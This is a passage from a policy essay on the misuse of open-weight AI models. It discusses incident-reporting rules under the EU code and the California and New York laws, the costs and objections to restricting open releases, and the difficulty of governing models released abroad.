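Shared records could help more people recognise the same kind of misuse. The EU code asks developers to record which model was involved, the evidence for its involvement, the events that led to the harm and any safeguards the user got around. Police, banks and security companies could use a similar form that accepts "unknown" as an answer. They would also need to record whether anyone had modified the model, since most published accounts leave this out.

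The state laws will produce much less detail. California must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The summaries will contain only anonymous totals, so researchers won't be able to match cases with police records, which they would need to do to estimate how many incidents are missing. The legal thresholds are also so high that thousands of frauds could be committed with misused open weights without any appearing in a summary.

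The public can report incidents to both state offices. The offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, although a victim or security researcher may be more likely than the developer to know about misuse at home.

A more detailed database could expose victims or show criminals which methods work, so some entries would have to stay confidential. Approved researchers could still compare those entries with police files if both used the same case numbers.

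### Costs and objections

Restrictions on open releases could slow research and strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Özcan and colleagues accept that this matters, although they found little direct evidence of the economic value of advanced open-weight models. They propose strict conditions only for models whose risks justify them, and Tse and colleagues recommend light measures for models well below the frontier. These approaches would protect most open research, but a researcher who needs the most capable model would still have to wait or apply for access.

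Rules can also burden small developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York now uses revenue rather than computing power to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The EU code allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. But a small company can publish a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledged that it might need another law to cover such companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, so the burden may spread unless the Commission raises the threshold.

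Searching harder for hidden misuse could mean more surveillance. This concern is stronger for identity checks and the monitoring of hosted models, which affect many lawful users. None of the three laws requires developers to watch what people do on their own computers, and patching and data filtering don't involve watching users.

Models released abroad are the hardest problem for any one government. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that make models available in the EU, including as downloads, but fining a company doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Licences don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence banned it.

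An offender needs only one unfiltered model, so a single developer can undo the caution of all the others. If five developers publish equally capable models and each independently has an 80% chance of filtering out dangerous biology, the chance that all five do so is only 33% (0.8⁵). International agreement would help, but Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Z.ai helped write a stricter framework, which suggests that some Chinese developers may accept one.

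A government can speed up patching, require DNA screening and help victims without a foreign developer's consent, and these measures work just as well against a model published abroad. They do little about images that an offender makes and keeps at home.
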